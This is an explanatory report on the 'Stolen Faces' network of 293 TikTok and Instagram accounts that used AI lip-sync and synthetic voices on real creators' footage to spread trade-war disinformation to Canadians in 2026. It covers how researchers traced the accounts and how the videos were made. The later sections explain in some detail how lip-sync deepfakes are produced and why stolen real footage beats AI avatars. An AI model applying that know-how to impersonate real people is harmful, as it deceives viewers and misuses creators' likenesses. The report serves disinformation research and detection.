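# The "Stolen Faces" deepfake network and the U.S.–Canada trade war

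## The report, the trade war and the votes of autumn 2026

The "Stolen Faces" network is a group of at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that took videos of real online creators and used AI to give them new voices and lip movements. The accounts used the altered videos to spread divisive and often false commentary to Canadians about the trade war with the United States. In *Stolen Faces*, Steel (2026) counted 3,201 videos from these accounts between 7 August and 4 November 2026, with 22.1 million plays. About 84% of the videos concerned Canada, and videos about the trade war drew 71% of the plays. The researchers could not identify the operators but concluded that the accounts are almost certainly run from outside North America.

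The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University in Montreal published the report on 12 November 2026. The centre studies how digital media and technology affect public life and policy. Its Media Ecosystem Observatory, which produced the report, monitors what circulates online in Canada and investigates suspicious activity. The eight authors are Aengus Bridgman, Esli Chan, David Hobson, Sequoia Kim, Mathieu Lavigne, Manon Paquet, Chris Ross and Ben Steel.

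The centre classes *Stolen Faces* as an incident report, a short study of one event. It appeared eight days after the researchers stopped collecting data, while the accounts were still posting, so the true totals are probably higher than the published ones. The network was the researchers' third such discovery of the year. In April 2026 they described 20 YouTube channels selling stories about secession to Albertans, and in June they described 340 Facebook pages that earned money from AI-generated fake news. Steel and the other authors count all three among a growing number of foreign operations aimed at Canadians. They found no visible way that the newest one makes money.

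Press coverage relies on the same count. *Network of deepfake videos spreading 'politically divisive' falsehoods in Canada* (2026), a Canadian Press story run by CityNews, takes its figures from the McGill report. *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers' faces to spread political disinformation* (Serapio, 2026) does too, and adds interviews with an Alberta commentator and a media expert. The agreement between these accounts therefore doesn't independently confirm the numbers.

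### Terms

A deepfake is a video, image or sound that someone has made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. For example, an advertisement might show a famous hockey player recommending an investment scheme he has never heard of. A lip-sync deepfake keeps real footage of a person and redraws only the mouth and lower face to fit new speech. The new speech can come from a synthetic voice, which is speech that AI generates, whether or not it imitates a particular person. One example is the voice that reads web pages aloud on a phone.

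An AI avatar is an on-screen speaker that AI generates entirely, without footage of a real person. *Des comptes Instagram font réciter à leurs avatars IA érotisés des blagues* (Loupia, 2026) describes one called Elyna, a stand-up comedian with 110,000 Instagram followers. A suspicious viewer will find no real person behind Elyna, but looking up a face from the Stolen Faces videos may well lead to a real creator with a real following and years of genuine posts.

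An inauthentic network is a set of accounts that the same people run while hiding who they are and posing as unrelated individuals. Each start of a video counts as one play, even when the same person watches it again, so the 22.1 million plays may come from a much smaller number of people.

### The trade war

According to the NATO Association of Canada's *The Instrumentalization of Disinformation in the US-Canada Trade War*, trade between Canada and the United States passed $1 trillion in 2024 for the third year in a row, and Canada buys 17% of U.S. exports. Much of that trade is free of tariffs (taxes on imported goods) under a pact with Mexico that Canadians call CUSMA and Americans call USMCA.

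President Donald Trump opened the dispute soon after he returned to office in January 2025. Grantham-Philips (2026) sets out the sequence in *Trump's trade war with Canada*. Trump declared an emergency over migration and drugs to justify a 25% tariff on Canadian imports, which began on 4 March 2025. Within days he exempted goods that complied with the U.S.–Mexico–Canada Agreement. Tariffs on steel, aluminum and cars followed, and on 1 August 2025 he raised the general rate to 35% on a range of Canadian goods. Canada retaliated, then dropped many of its own tariffs later in August to help the talks along. Trump also suggested that Canada could become "the 51st state", which outraged Canadians and turned a dispute over tariffs into one over sovereignty.

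In February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the tariffs that Trump had based on emergency powers, including those on Canada. The duties on steel, aluminum and cars have a different legal basis and stayed in place. By June the pact itself was in doubt. BNN Bloomberg's *LeBlanc says it's not a 'one-way conversation' after G7 meeting* (2026) reported that the U.S. government was signalling that it would not simply approve an extension. Dominic LeBlanc is the Canadian minister responsible for trade with the United States.

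When the first Stolen Faces videos appeared in August, negotiators were trying to reach a deal before a new 50% tariff took effect. BNN Bloomberg's *Trump extends tariff deadline as Canada, U.S. attempt to hammer out deal* (2026) reports that Trump extended the deadline by three days on the evening of 18 August. On 21 August, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney suspended the talks and called his negotiators home. Hislop (2026), in *Carney Ends Trade Talks as Trump Moves the Goalposts*, quotes his statement that last-minute changes to the American terms were "unfair, uneconomic" and cast doubt on the reliability of any deal.

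The tariff began that midnight. It covered about 5% of what Canada ships to the United States each year, from hockey sticks to tongue depressors, according to PBS News' *U.S. imposes 50% tariffs on $20 billion worth of Canadian products* (2026). Baxter (2026), in *Five Things*, values the goods at $28 billion, evidently the same sum in Canadian dollars, and says the Canadian government was preparing to match the tariff dollar for dollar. Smith (2026), in *Walking away from a bad deal at the last minute*, noted that the Canadian countermeasures were to follow after Labour Day (7 September).

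The two governments disagree about what broke the talks. *LeBlanc fields questions about trade negotiations with Trump administration* (2026), a Canadian Press story in the Brandon Sun, gives the fullest account. Carney said that Trump's team wanted to limit Canada's freedom to make trade deals with other countries, endanger its protections for language and culture, and keep hefty tariffs on some automobiles. Jamieson Greer, the U.S. trade representative, replied that this went "far beyond anything we've discussed". At a parliamentary committee on 17 November, the Conservative MP Jacob Mantle asked LeBlanc who was telling the truth. Mantle pointed out that CUSMA already bars its members from trade agreements with non-market economies, so an American demand of that sort would be less new than Carney had implied. LeBlanc answered that Mantle was assuming the conversation had been about non-market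 economies. He stood by Carney's version but gave few details, because he and Greer had agreed not to discuss the negotiations in public.

From August to November, the dispute had real deadlines and large sums at stake, and even members of Parliament could not find out what the negotiators had said to each other. The network's most-played story, a fabricated "48-hour ultimatum" from Trump, resembled actual events.

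Trump escalated again in September with executive orders that banned some Canadian products and imposed new tariffs. BNN Bloomberg's *Trump escalates trade war with product bans, new tariffs on Canada* (2026) dates the orders to about 9 September. The banned goods included motorcycles and some alcohol and dairy products, according to the Brandon Sun. Trump based both the 50% tariff and the bans on Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930. It lets a president impose duties of up to 50% on goods from a country that discriminates against American commerce, and exclude them if the discrimination continues. According to Mann's *Section 338 Tariffs on Canada Explained* (2026), the 50% duty applies even to goods covered by the trade pact, and opponents were challenging it in court by 21 October. A separate 10% duty, which the U.S. government linked to claims of forced labour in supply chains, was in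 force by November.

The tone improved after the American midterm elections. On 12 November, the day *Stolen Faces* appeared, Greer said on television that the two governments had spoken in the past few days and were working on a deal, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. spoke with Canada about trade deal in past few days* (2026). About ten days later he said they were close to a deal, according to the headline of Global News' *'We are close,' to deal with Canada, Trump's trade representative says*. On 25 November there was still no deal, and Greer described the talks as stuck on steel, aluminum, cars and a few other points, according to Caruso-Moro (2026), in *U.S. trade deal must 'accommodate' Canada, says Trump's representative*.

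### The votes

Steel and colleagues write that the network started during a run of four votes: Quebec's election, Alberta's referendum, British Columbia's election and the U.S. midterms. Serapio noted that the network's videos dealt with all four.

The Parti Québécois, which wants Quebec to leave Canada, won enough seats in the provincial election on 5 October to form a minority government. CP24's *Leaders react as Parti Québécois forms minority government* (2026) describes the result as opening the way to an eventual third referendum on sovereignty. Quebecers voted against sovereignty in 1980 and 1995. The party won 59 of 127 seats, five short of a majority, on 28% of the vote, according to the election-night count in Planète 100.3's *Un gouvernement minoritaire pour le Parti québécois* (2026). The Liberals won 40 seats, the Conservatives 19 and the left-wing Québec solidaire nine. The Coalition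 avenir Québec, which had governed until then, lost every seat it held. About six weeks before the election, Carney had claimed that American negotiators had threatened Canada's protections for language.

Alberta also held its referendum in October. Online campaigns in the province had addressed secession since at least the spring, when the McGill researchers found the 20 YouTube channels promoting it. With Quebec's result, the referendum put the country's unity in question in two provinces while the federal government was arguing with Washington over tariffs.

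The U.S. midterms on 3 November were the vote most directly relevant to the trade war. Democrats won control of Congress from January 2027 and said that ending the dispute with Canada would be a top priority. The Brandon Sun cautions that Trump can veto a repeal and that Democrats may struggle to find the supermajority needed to override him. It adds that observers expect Democrats to target only the Section 338 measures and leave the tariffs on particular industries and the forced-labour duty in place, because the party has protectionists of its own.

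The earliest videos came two weeks before the talks collapsed, so the collapse cannot have prompted the network's creation, although it gave the accounts material as they grew. The operators could have had Quebec's October election in mind from the start, because the province fixes its election dates well ahead. But the videos' subjects that autumn don't show that the operators wanted to sway Canadian voters, because someone who simply wanted a Canadian audience would have picked much the same ones.

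### Timeline, 7 August to 20 November 2026

- **7 August:** The network posts the earliest videos in the McGill data.
- **18 August:** Trump gives the negotiators three more days to avoid the 50% tariff.
- **21 August:** Carney suspends the trade talks.
- **22 August:** The 50% tariff takes effect, and Canada promises to match it.
- **About 9 September:** Trump bans some Canadian products and adds new tariffs.
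- **5 October:** The Parti Québécois wins a minority government in Quebec.
- **October:** Alberta holds its referendum.
- **3 November:** Democrats sweep the U.S. midterms.
- **4 November:** The McGill researchers stop collecting data.
- **11 November:** All 293 accounts are still active.
- **12 November:** The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy publishes *Stolen Faces*. Greer says that the two governments are in contact over a deal.
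- **13 November:** TikTok says that it has taken down accounts associated with the network, according to CTV News' *TikTok says it has taken down deepfake videos spreading trade falsehoods* (2026).
- **17 November:** LeBlanc tells MPs that a deal with the United States is still possible.
- **19 November:** LeBlanc briefs an advisory committee on economic relations with the United States, its first such meeting since the midterms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *LeBlanc gives update on U.S. trade talks to Canada-U.S. advisory committee* (2026).
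- **20 November:** TikTok announces the worldwide launch of a detection tool for public figures, as reported in Satellifacts' *TikTok : lancement d'un outil de détection de deepfakes* (2026). Politicians and accounts with many followers can use it to find and report AI-generated content that shows them without their consent, according to Noovo Info's *Contenus générés par l'IA* (2026).

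## How the researchers traced and counted the accounts

### From one account to 293

The McGill researchers begin their description of the network with Raven, an Instagram account. On 25 October 2026, Raven posted a video of the American creator Ashley Hetherington, altered to make her appear to talk about Canadian job losses, U.S. tariffs and Alberta's referendum. Steel and colleagues traced the same format, titles, captions and typos across Instagram and TikTok and identified 257 TikTok accounts and 36 Instagram accounts. Over the 89 days from 7 August to 4 November, these accounts posted 3,201 videos, about 11 per account.

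Investigators usually do a search like this in rounds. They copy a distinctive phrase from a suspicious post, search the platform for it and open the accounts that come up. They then search for phrases from those accounts. They also check the videos, because an account that shares a caption with Raven but shows someone's ordinary holiday footage probably doesn't belong. The search ends when no new accounts turn up or the investigators decide to stop.

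Three of the eight authors had described such a search in more detail in April, in *Slopaganda* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026), which investigated secession videos aimed at Albertans. The researchers started from Canadian Reporter, a YouTube channel that others had already documented. They used its video titles as search terms, and YouTube returned more than 1,000 channels. They then measured how closely each channel's titles resembled those of Canadian Reporter and set a very high threshold, which left 35 channels with near-identical phrasing. Finally, they checked the 35 by hand, dropped any that were real or plausibly authentic or that didn't concentrate on Alberta secession, and kept 20.

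The manual review removed 15 of the 35 channels, so near-identical titles were not enough by themselves. Ross and colleagues checked the remaining 20 channels' videos for five signs of coordination: similar language, the same news clips, overlapping titles, templated introductions and repeated claims.

Steel and colleagues describe their own search more briefly. Where they introduce the network, they name the four features they traced, but they don't give a similarity threshold, the number of rejected candidates or an example of a shared typo. They also don't say whether an account had to match on all four features or only some. A reader can follow the general method but couldn't repeat the search from this description and expect to get 293 accounts.

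### Why a shared typo counts for more than a shared topic

Many unconnected people were posting about tariffs in the autumn of 2026 because tariffs were in the news, so a shared interest in the topic was almost no evidence that two accounts had the same operator. A shared, unusual typing error is stronger evidence, because two strangers writing about the same event will rarely make the same mistake in the same phrase. The error is much more likely to recur when one person pastes the same title into 50 accounts.

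Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose that one in five unrelated political accounts posted a tariff video, and that nearly every account in the network did. Finding a tariff video on an account then multiplies the odds that it belongs to the network by about five. Suppose also that one in 10,000 unrelated accounts would make a particular error in a video's title, and that half the network's accounts made it. Finding that error multiplies the odds by 5,000.

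Even a clue that strong can produce false matches in a large search. Among a million unrelated accounts, an error with a chance of one in 10,000 would turn up about 100 times by coincidence. If half of a 293-account network shared the error, there would be about 147 real matches, so roughly two in five of all matches would be false. Requiring a second, independent error of the same rarity would reduce the expected number of coincidences to 0.01. This is why it helps to combine typos with titles, captions and format.

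Such errors often aren't independent, because anyone who copies a caption copies all of its mistakes. Copying is common on TikTok. In Michigan Public's *This TikTok video is fake, but every word was taken* (2025), a creator named Palmer called it rampant and described accounts on which an AI-generated person recited her words. An unrelated spammer who noticed that the Stolen Faces videos did well could have copied their titles, typos included, onto his own videos, which would have made him look like part of the network.

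Shared tools could have the same effect. If some of the matching text came from automatic subtitles, two unconnected operators using the same software could get the same misspelling of a politician's name. Some misspellings, such as "tarrifs", are also common enough to appear in unconnected accounts.

A shared supplier is harder to rule out. In *#PuppetMaster*, Fulde-Hardy traced some of the inauthentic Facebook accounts in Spamouflage, a Chinese influence operation, to a seller who mostly used the name Salva Store and was probably in Bangladesh. Unconnected customers of the same seller could end up with accounts that have similar names, pictures and registration details. If the seller also provided scripts or finished videos, even the typos would match. A shared typo can show that the text of two posts has a common source, but further evidence is needed to show that the same people control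 both accounts.

Other investigations have met the same difficulty. In *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026), DFRLab grouped at least 25 accounts, partly because most had identical or near-identical profile pictures, and cautiously wrote that they "appeared to coordinate". During Canada's 2025 federal election, Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues, in *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites*, compared a set of deceptive Facebook pages with a far larger global network. The pages had similar names, but the researchers found that naming conventions didn't conclusively link the two.

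Timing can help distinguish coordinated accounts from copycats. Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Facebook's News Slop Economy* that the operators of 340 Facebook pages had created and renamed them in synchronized batches. A spammer can copy a caption weeks after it appears, but he is unlikely to have registered his account in the same batch as strangers' accounts. Steel and colleagues used registration times and posting hours as evidence of location for accounts in their network. The registration times could also help show whether the accounts were created together.

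The researchers picked the 293 accounts because they shared a format and wording, so it would be circular to count those similarities as further evidence that one group runs them. The researchers didn't select accounts by registration date or posting hours, so if those also line up, they are separate evidence.

None of this makes a large number of false matches likely. The videos took some work to produce, and a stranger would be unlikely to arrive independently at both the network's wording and its way of altering real creators' footage. It is more plausible that the count may include a few copycats or customers of the same supplier. Several dozen such accounts could be removed without changing the main findings.

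### How fast the network grew

Steel and colleagues report the network's activity at the start and end of the collection period. The last row and last column are calculated from their figures.

| | Start (August) | End (November) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active accounts | 3 | 157 | 52 times as many |
| Videos a day | 2 | 108 | 54 times as many |
| Videos a day per active account | 0.67 | 0.69 | almost none |

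Each active account posted about 0.7 videos a day in both August and November, so nearly all of the growth in daily videos came from adding accounts. At the August rate, 157 accounts would have produced about 105 videos a day, three fewer than the November figure. One Instagram account that the researchers describe in detail posted six videos between 23 and 30 October, which is close to the average.

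The operators could instead have increased output by posting ten videos a day from each account. Spreading videos across many accounts makes each one look more like an ordinary person's and means that losing any one account matters little. It isn't clear from the figures whether the operators had either advantage in mind. But they went from three accounts to 293 in 89 days, bringing an average of more than three a day into use, which shows that they could get new accounts without much trouble.

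The 157 "active" accounts produced only 108 videos a day, so "active" must cover a period longer than a day. The daily rates are presumably averages over a week or so. All 293 accounts were also described as "still active" on 11 November, but this most likely means that they were still online. A little over half of the accounts were therefore posting regularly at the end of the collection period.

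A rise from 2 videos a day to 108 is a factor of 54. If growth was steady, the doubling time is the length of the period multiplied by ln 2 and divided by ln 54:

89 × 0.693 ÷ 3.989 ≈ 15.5 days

On this assumption, output and the number of active accounts both doubled about every 15 to 16 days. The starting figure of "two videos a day" could be rounded from anything between 1.5 and 2.5, which would put the doubling time for output between 14.4 and 16.4 days. If the figures are averages for the first and last weeks, whose midpoints are 83 days apart, the doubling time falls to about 14 days.

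The published total does not fit the assumption of steady percentage growth. A network that began at 2 videos a day and grew by the same percentage every day until it reached 108 would have posted about 2,400 videos, but this one posted 3,201. If it had added the same number of extra videos each day, it would have posted about 4,950. For part of the autumn, the network must have posted more videos than steady doubling would have produced, perhaps because it expanded quickly at first and more slowly later. The doubling time is best read as an average for those three months. It would be a poor guide to later growth, because another 89 days at that pace would have ended with more than 5,800 videos a day.

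### What the counts leave out

Steel and colleagues call their counts an underestimate because the network kept posting and expanding after data collection ended. At about 100 videos a day, the accounts would have added about 700 more between 5 and 11 November, over a fifth of the published total, and new accounts would have raised the figure further. Older videos would also have kept gaining plays.

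Such counts depend heavily on when the researchers stop looking. In the 2025 election investigation, Lavigne, Abrahams and their colleagues went from identifying just over 40 Facebook pages to 83 in a week. The total can grow both because operators add pages and because investigators get better at finding them, and it can't be used on its own to tell how much each contributed.

The search covered only TikTok and Instagram, so the count of 293 also leaves out any accounts the same people may have run elsewhere. Because the search relied on matching features, it would have missed an account with a different video style and newly written captions, even if the same operator ran it.

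Deletions may have affected the early figures especially. If the search began with Raven's video, it can't have started before 25 October, only ten days before the collection closed. The researchers would then have gathered most of the August and September material from whatever was still online. Any accounts that TikTok, Instagram or the operators had already removed would be missing, which would make the network look smaller in August than it was and its growth look steeper.

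The Canadian Digital Media Research Network, which published the secession and Facebook investigations, had this problem in an earlier study, *August 3 bot activity on X related to rally in Kirkland Lake* (2024). Its researchers had screenshots of 300 accounts, 98% of which had since disappeared. They wrote that there were clear limits to what they could do without data from the platforms, and complained that X, Meta (which owns Instagram) and TikTok were all making access worse.

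*Stolen Faces* draws on play counts, posting and registration times, language settings, and the countries in which accounts and followers were registered, which is evidently more than a viewer sees while scrolling. In introducing the network, the researchers don't say whether they obtained this data through a platform's research programme, a commercial service, their own collection software or some other means. The method matters because each could miss different accounts or videos.

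Nothing in their findings suggests they had the platforms' internal records, such as the devices and internet addresses from which people log in. Those records could resolve much of the doubt about false matches, since 50 accounts that share one phone probably share an owner. Outsiders also can't normally see what TikTok recommends to each user. In CEPREMAP's *Violences sur TikTok* (2026), French researchers analysed nearly a million public videos about protests that autumn but couldn't rule out effects from private messages or personalized recommendations. They asked TikTok users to donate their viewing histories to fill the gap.

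The researchers' warning that their counts may be too low covers only what they missed. False matches would make the counts too high, and readers can't judge how many there might be without knowing how the researchers decided which accounts to include. The Carnegie Endowment (2022), an American think tank, advises investigators of influence operations to ask whether other explanations might fit, and to explain both a method and its weaknesses. For this network, the most useful additions would be the full list of accounts, the wording that linked them, and the accounts the researchers considered but rejected.

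No outside group appears to have published its own map of the network. The press repeated the McGill counts, though Serapio also spoke to Cole Bennett, an Alberta commentator whose followers had sent him videos that paired his face with an AI voice. His testimony is independent evidence that someone was making such videos in October, but the article doesn't link them to any of the 293 accounts.

TikTok, which can see its internal records, came closest to providing outside confirmation. When it announced its takedown on 13 November, it had presumably agreed that at least some of the accounts broke its rules. CTV News's summary of the announcement gave no number, so it doesn't show whether TikTok's investigators would have identified the same 257 accounts as part of the network. The removals also make an independent check harder, because anyone who wants to examine those accounts now needs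 copies saved before they went offline.

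## How footage of real creators was turned into fake commentary

The operators of the Stolen Faces network took short clips from videos that real creators had already posted. For each fake, they wrote or generated a script, had a synthetic voice read it, looped the clip until the voice had finished, and redrew the creator's mouth to fit the new words. Steel and colleagues found this technique throughout the network, but they inferred it from the finished videos, so the exact order of the steps is partly a guess. The looping probably came before the redrawing, because the mouth has to follow new words all the way through.

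### Ashley Hetherington's 21 seconds

On 17 June 2026, Hetherington posted a four-minute TikTok about dating as a Christian woman. The Raven account copied the first 21 seconds and stretched them to fill 200 seconds for its 25 October Instagram reel about tariffs and Alberta.

The reel plays those seconds forward, then backward, then forward again. Each pass begins on the frame where the last one stopped, so Hetherington's head doesn't jump as it would if the clip restarted every 21 seconds. A round trip takes 42 seconds, and the reel contains about nine and a half passes. The reversal may have come from the lip-sync software rather than a deliberate choice. Such software needs a rule for when the sound outlasts the picture, and running the clip back and forth is a simple one.

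Reversed footage of someone talking usually looks wrong immediately, mainly because of the mouth. The operators had replaced the mouth, and a slow nod or a blink looks much the same in either direction. A patient viewer could still notice the same gesture appear twice every 42 seconds, but someone who scrolled on after ten seconds would see no repetition.

Hetherington's full video was long enough to cover the script without looping, but the operators may have wanted a short stretch in which she faced the camera steadily. *From Inpainting to Editing* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that common lip-sync methods produce errors and visible flaws when something covers the face or the head moves a lot. A short clip is easier to check for such moments than a long one.

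### How pixel correlations reveal the redrawn mouth

Steel and colleagues aligned Raven's reel with the original video and compared Hetherington's hair, eyes and mouth separately, pixel by pixel. The median correlation, where 1 means identical, was 0.90 for the hair, 0.84 for the eyes and 0.61 for the mouth.

The usual formula for such a correlation is:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

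Here x is the value of a pixel in the original frame, such as its brightness, and y is the value of the same pixel in the reel. The barred letters are the averages for the region. The result is high when the same places are brighter than average in both frames.

A region of four pixels might have brightness values of 10, 20, 30 and 40. If the copy is slightly brighter, with values of 15, 25, 35 and 45, the correlation is still 1, because the pattern of light and dark hasn't changed. If a new mouth shape rearranges the values to 10, 40, 20 and 30, the correlation falls to 0.4.

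Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one picture that a straight-line relationship with the other can account for. That share is about 81% for the hair, 71% for the eyes and 37% for the mouth. The mouth's correlation of 0.61 doesn't mean that 61% of its pixels match.

Even an honest copy would rarely score 1 everywhere, because platforms compress and resize videos when people upload them. A redrawn mouth wouldn't score zero either. It still has the same person's lips, chin and skin in the same place under the same light, and two different sentences will sometimes call for similar mouth shapes. The evidence of alteration is therefore the gap between the mouth and the rest of the head. Other explanations for the reel would produce different patterns:

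| Possible explanation | Hair and eyes | Mouth |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reposted the video and changed only the sound | High | High |
| Hetherington recorded a new video in the same spot | Low | Low |
| AI generated the entire video in her likeness | Low | Low |
| Someone kept the real footage and redrew the mouth | High | Lower |

Nobody can repeat 21 seconds of their own head movements frame for frame, so the video cannot be a new recording. An AI-generated imitation would not match frame for frame either, unless it copied the footage directly.

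Compression could account for some of the gap, since it tends to blur moving areas more than still ones, and a speaker's mouth moves constantly. But eyes also move, and Hetherington's still scored 0.84. Measuring an ordinary repost of the TikTok the same way would show how much of the gap comes from compression alone. The sound is further evidence that the mouth was altered, because if Raven had left it alone, her lips would have kept forming words about dating while the voice talked about Alberta.

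### Andrei Jikh's six scripts

Between 23 and 30 October, another of the network's Instagram accounts posted six reels made from a single clip of the creator Andrei Jikh. His head, eyes and shoulders move the same way in all six, but his mouth moves differently in each. Jikh can't have said six different things while making exactly the same movements, so at most one reel could show what his mouth really did. A viewer could work this out without finding the original clip.

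The six scripts contradict one another. In one reel, Jikh appears to say that Canada's economy is collapsing, and in another that Canada is building a future beyond the United States. The reel of 26 October is about a "real estate correction". According to CityNews, narrators across the network present themselves as Canadian in some videos and American in others. The operators evidently reused a creator's face for whatever script came next and made little effort to give each face a consistent character.

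The operators reused stories as well as faces. CityNews reports that the invented "48-hour ultimatum" from Trump appeared in 161 videos on 129 accounts. There were only 32 more videos than accounts, so at least 97 of the accounts must have posted the story just once, and someone following one of those accounts would not have seen it repeated there. The figure counts videos that told the same story, so their wording may have varied, although the network's shared typos suggest that the operators copied a lot of text.

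Keeping faces and scripts separate makes production cheap, because ten clips and ten scripts can be combined into 100 videos without any new filming. The technically difficult part is altering the creator's mouth movements in each video to match the script.

### Fitting a mouth to new speech

A text-to-speech program turns the script into sound. Most people notice quickly when lips and words don't match, so the operators did more than lay the new voice over the old footage.

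Lip-sync software avoids the mismatch by changing the picture to fit the sound. Film companies can use the same technique to dub an actor into another language.

Most lip-sync systems blank out the lower face in every frame and use an AI model to fill it in. The model receives the rest of the frame, some uncovered pictures of the same person and a numerical description of the speech at that moment, then generates a mouth that fits all three. The speech matters because sounds constrain the lips, which close for "p", "b" and "m", for example, and open wide for "ah".

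Developers train such a model on ordinary videos of people talking. They cover the mouth, give the model the soundtrack and have it generate the missing mouth movements. They then compare the result with the original footage and adjust the model to reduce the difference. Nobody has to label the videos, because the original footage shows the correct movements.

Covering part of the face causes a problem when someone later supplies different speech. The cheeks and jaw around the covered area still move with the old words, and according to He and colleagues, a model can come to rely on these visible hints more than on the sound. The new mouth then partly follows the old speech. Covering the face also hides shadows, or a hand passing in front of the chin, which the model then has to invent.

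The ideal training material would be pairs of videos that are identical except for the mouth, but nobody can film the same person saying two different things with the same movements. He et al. made artificial pairs instead. They put new words into real videos with a model that covers part of the face and fills it back in, then trained a second model to turn the altered videos back into the real ones. Because the second model's training target is always genuine footage, it doesn't learn to reproduce the first model's mistakes. It can also work from the whole, uncovered face.

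*VidDub* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead swapped in speech from a different clip for 30% of the clips in one stage of training. For those clips, it stopped penalizing the model for departing from the original mouth and scored the new mouth only on how well it matched the new sound. The rest of the picture still had to match the original. On HDTF, a standard set of talking-face videos, this raised the average synchronization score from 7.986 to 9.422.

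That score, Sync-C, comes from SyncNet, a separate model that estimates how well mouth movements match the audio. Wav2Lip (2020), the best-known early lip-sync system, used the same idea in its training. Most newer systems use diffusion, in which a model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. Diffusion used to be slow, but Liu and colleagues cut the number of steps from 48 to two with little loss of quality.

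The table gives their HDTF results when the original speech is replaced, with real footage for comparison. FVD measures how much the generated videos differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. The last column is the error rate of a lip-reading program that uses only the video, without sound. It can exceed 100% because the program sometimes adds words that nobody spoke.

| | Sync-C | FVD | Lip-reading errors |
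|---|---|---|---|
| Real video with its own sound | 8.723 | – | 17% |
| Real video with new speech and no editing | 1.283 | – | – |
| Wav2Lip | 8.782 | 129.51 | 109% |
| LatentSync 1.6 | 8.160 | 28.05 | 102% |
| VidDub | 10.102 | 27.66 | 50% |

The operators had reason to redraw the mouth. In the second row, where new speech plays over an unedited picture, the score falls from 8.723 to 1.283. Wav2Lip could already fix the timing in 2020, and most progress since then has been in picture quality. *UniSync* (2026) describes blurred texture as the typical flaw of older systems. Newer systems that cover the mouth can leave slightly mismatched colour where the new area meets the old skin.

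VidDub scores higher for synchronization than real speech does, which Liu and colleagues take as a warning that the measure doesn't capture naturalness. But the lip-reading program misread half the words from VidDub's mouths, compared with about a sixth from real ones, and could make out almost nothing from the older systems. Few people who watch videos on a phone can lip-read, so a mouth that opens and closes at the right moments may satisfy them.

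Liu and colleagues also asked 15 bilingual raters to compare VidDub with other systems in a blind test. Against LatentSync, VidDub won 123 of 150 comparisons on synchronization but only 46 on preserving the person's identity, and overall preferences split almost evenly, 73 to 77. The raters compared the generated videos with each other rather than with real footage, so their answers don't measure how often such videos would fool people.

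Video length is no longer much of an obstacle to dubbing. VidDub processes a long video in overlapping windows of about 3.4 seconds and blends them together. A reel as long as Raven's would take about 75 windows at 24 frames a second. In 60-second tests, the mouth was still well synchronized with the audio in the final five seconds.

Nobody has publicly established which software the network used. It can't have started with VidDub, since that paper came out in November and the first videos date from August. The operators didn't need the newest research, because tools for this work have been available for years and require less and less expertise. *SyncEdit* (2026), for example, presents a method that gets competitive results from an existing audio-driven video model without further training.

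### How much of the material was synthetic

The McGill researchers classed the voices in 94% of the network's videos as AI-made and judged about 46% of the scripts to be fully machine-written, according to *Désinformation* (2026), an article by the Quebec technology publication Mon Carnet. They also identified 226 people whose likenesses the network had used.

The first two figures depend on detection, and every detector makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some AI-made material and flags some human material by accident. If both error rates are known, the true share can be estimated:

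true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Detector errors would affect the two figures differently. As an invented example, suppose a voice detector catches every synthetic voice but also wrongly flags 20% of human ones, which would be a poor performance. The true share of synthetic voices would still be 92.5%, close to the published 94%, because there would be few human voices to wrongly flag.

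The figure for scripts is much more sensitive to detector errors. With the same error rates, the true share of machine-written scripts would be about 33% instead of 46%. If the detector caught only 80% of machine-written scripts and wrongly flagged 5% of human ones, the true share would be about 55%. Given this range, "roughly half" is a safer estimate than 46%.

Repeated scripts add to the uncertainty. The 161 ultimatum videos make up about 5% of the network's output. If they all used one script and a detector misjudged it, the overall figure would shift by about five percentage points.

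The operators may not have written the scripts that weren't judged fully machine-written. Someone could have edited an AI draft or copied a real creator's commentary, as happened to Palmer in the case Michigan Public described. A detector would correctly label copied commentary as human-written, even though the person who posted it wrote none of it.

The count of 226 people is best read as a minimum, because it includes only those the researchers could identify. That gives an average of at most about 14 videos per identified person, and probably fewer, since some videos must have shown people nobody recognized and others apparently showed no real person. Steel and colleagues say the Hetherington technique accounts for "many" of the videos, and they calculate TikTok's labelling rate only for those built on real creators' footage. The rest presumably include AI avatars.

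### What a real face offers

Real footage has several advantages over an AI avatar. For the operators, these may have outweighed the trouble of finding it and the risk of being accused of stealing a face.

Footage of a real person is more convincing than generated video. Video models still have trouble imitating the way a speaker shifts her weight, glances away and moves her hands in time with her thoughts, all at once. The Next Web describes a YouTube operation that avoided this problem by hiring real presenters, at a documented rate of $26 a video, though its scripts, thumbnails and websites showed signs of AI. Mason Broxham and Jeremy Carrasco of the media intelligence firm Riddance AI, who investigated the operation, attribute the demand for cheap presenters to the difficulty of generating a believable one.

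Hiring presenters at $26 per video would have cost the Stolen Faces network about $83,000 for its 3,201 videos. The stolen clips were free, and the operators could use one clip for six scripts. Footage of a real person also includes a real setting, such as a bedroom or car. *UniSync* distinguishes dubbing, which keeps the existing background and lighting, from portrait animation, which makes a talking head from a still picture. Because the operators dubbed existing footage, they had to fake only one small part of the frame.

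Creators have trained themselves to hold a stranger's attention, too, and a thief gets the benefit of that skill. Tom's Guide's *Digital body snatchers* tells the story of Paige Davis, a creator whose stolen video had undergone nearly the opposite treatment. The thief kept her voice, gestures, clothes and car, and replaced her face. People have combined real and synthetic material in several ways:

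| Case | Taken from a real person | Made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen Faces reels | Face, body, movements and setting | Voice, mouth and often the script |
| Paige Davis's stolen video | Voice, body, movements and setting | Face |
| Recited commentary on TikTok | Words | Face and voice |
| Hired YouTube presenters | A paid performance | Script and thumbnails |

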